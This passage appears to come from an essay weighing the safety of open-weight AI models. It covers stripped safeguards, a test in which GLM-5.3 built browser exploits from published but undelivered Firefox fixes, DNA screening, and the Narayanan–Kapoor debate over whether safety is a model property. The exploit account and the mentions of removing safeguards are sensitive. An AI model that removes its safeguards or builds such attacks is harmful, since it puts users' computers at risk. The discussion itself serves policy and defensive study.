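The best reply is that a few months can be useful. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Fasano and colleagues note that those with access to Claude Mythos Preview had this head start before GLM-5.3 arrived. A new closed model starts another such period, so hosted controls still restrict the newest abilities even as they stop mattering for older ones.

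Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar argument about AI systems taking control from people. If closed systems were safe and about six months ahead, they could warn people about dangerous open ones and help them prepare. The essay describes human misuse as more troubling. The argument depends on the gap lasting. UK AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will match the large improvements of spring 2026 as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

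### Old models and better defences

Another objection is that a safeguard's failure may not matter forever. A 2026 model stripped of its safeguards will still work in 2030, but its abilities may no longer be dangerous. For example, if defenders use better models to repair software, the old model may find few flaws left to exploit.

The Firefox experiment shows a limit to this argument. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what the fixes were for and built attacks on six recent releases. Just loading a web page could have let an attacker read files on the user's computer. Each fix thus gave an existing model information about a flaw it might not have found on its own.

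An old model can therefore remain dangerous even as software improves. To defend better, companies would need to find more flaws and also deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Faster delivery would help against every attacker, whichever model they used.

Lambert has become less certain that open models pose little cyber risk. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he describes a wave of serious flaws disclosed in October 2026 as the point when the risks began to materialise. He thinks defenders have sped up their work and sees the strain on them as a sign that the system is responding. But he expects the rise in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

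Defences against biological misuse probably take longer to improve, because vaccines need testing, manufacturing and distribution. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, among other measures. This could stop someone from obtaining material even if a model had given them correct instructions. They would combine such defences with better safeguards and common standards for releasing models, since none is sufficient alone.

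### Is safety a property of a model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that people often mistakenly treat safety as a property of the model. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI safety is not a model property*, compares making a model that nobody can misuse to "trying to make a computer that can’t be used for bad things".

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A fraudulent email may ask someone to open an attachment to meet a deadline, just as a genuine email might. The harmful part is in the attachment, which the model never receives. To prevent phishing reliably, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

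They make the same argument about biology. Many of the questions a would-be attacker asks are ordinary laboratory questions, so a model could avoid giving attackers any useful help only by refusing to assist with bioengineering at all. If this is right, even a safeguard that nobody could remove would miss a good deal of misuse. Comparing how long controls last would then be a poor way to judge how much harm they prevent.

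Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that hosted models have an advantage, because a company can review hundreds of questions from one account or investigate after an attack, and both are easier than judging each question alone. They propose monitoring standards for anyone who hosts a model, open or closed. They also accept that models should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, whatever the purpose.

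Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some measures belong in the model and others around it, and that each choice needs care. Researchers on open-weight safeguards have a more specific reason to work on the model, because developers cannot impose outside controls on people who run their own copies. Casper and colleagues consider such controls, including customer checks and incident reporting, crucial. If these controls are absent and the weights contain no safeguard either, the only remaining protection is any obstacle between the model's answer and the harm.

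The exception that Narayanan and Kapoor allow is also a serious problem in practice. Casper and colleagues cite reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. The images are harmful whatever the user plans to do with them, so a model can refuse without more context. Scanning email or repairing software would not stop someone from making them at home.

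Hacking has changed since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor judged in their essay that open models' ability to find software flaws automatically added little risk. They reasoned that attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too. They recommended assessing the extra risk from each new model, and GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits would change that assessment.

Data filtering avoids the need to judge a user's purpose, but it denies a legitimate virologist the same help it denies an attacker. That loss may be acceptable for a small set of exceptionally dangerous facts, but accepting it for the ability to write a persuasive email would be absurd.
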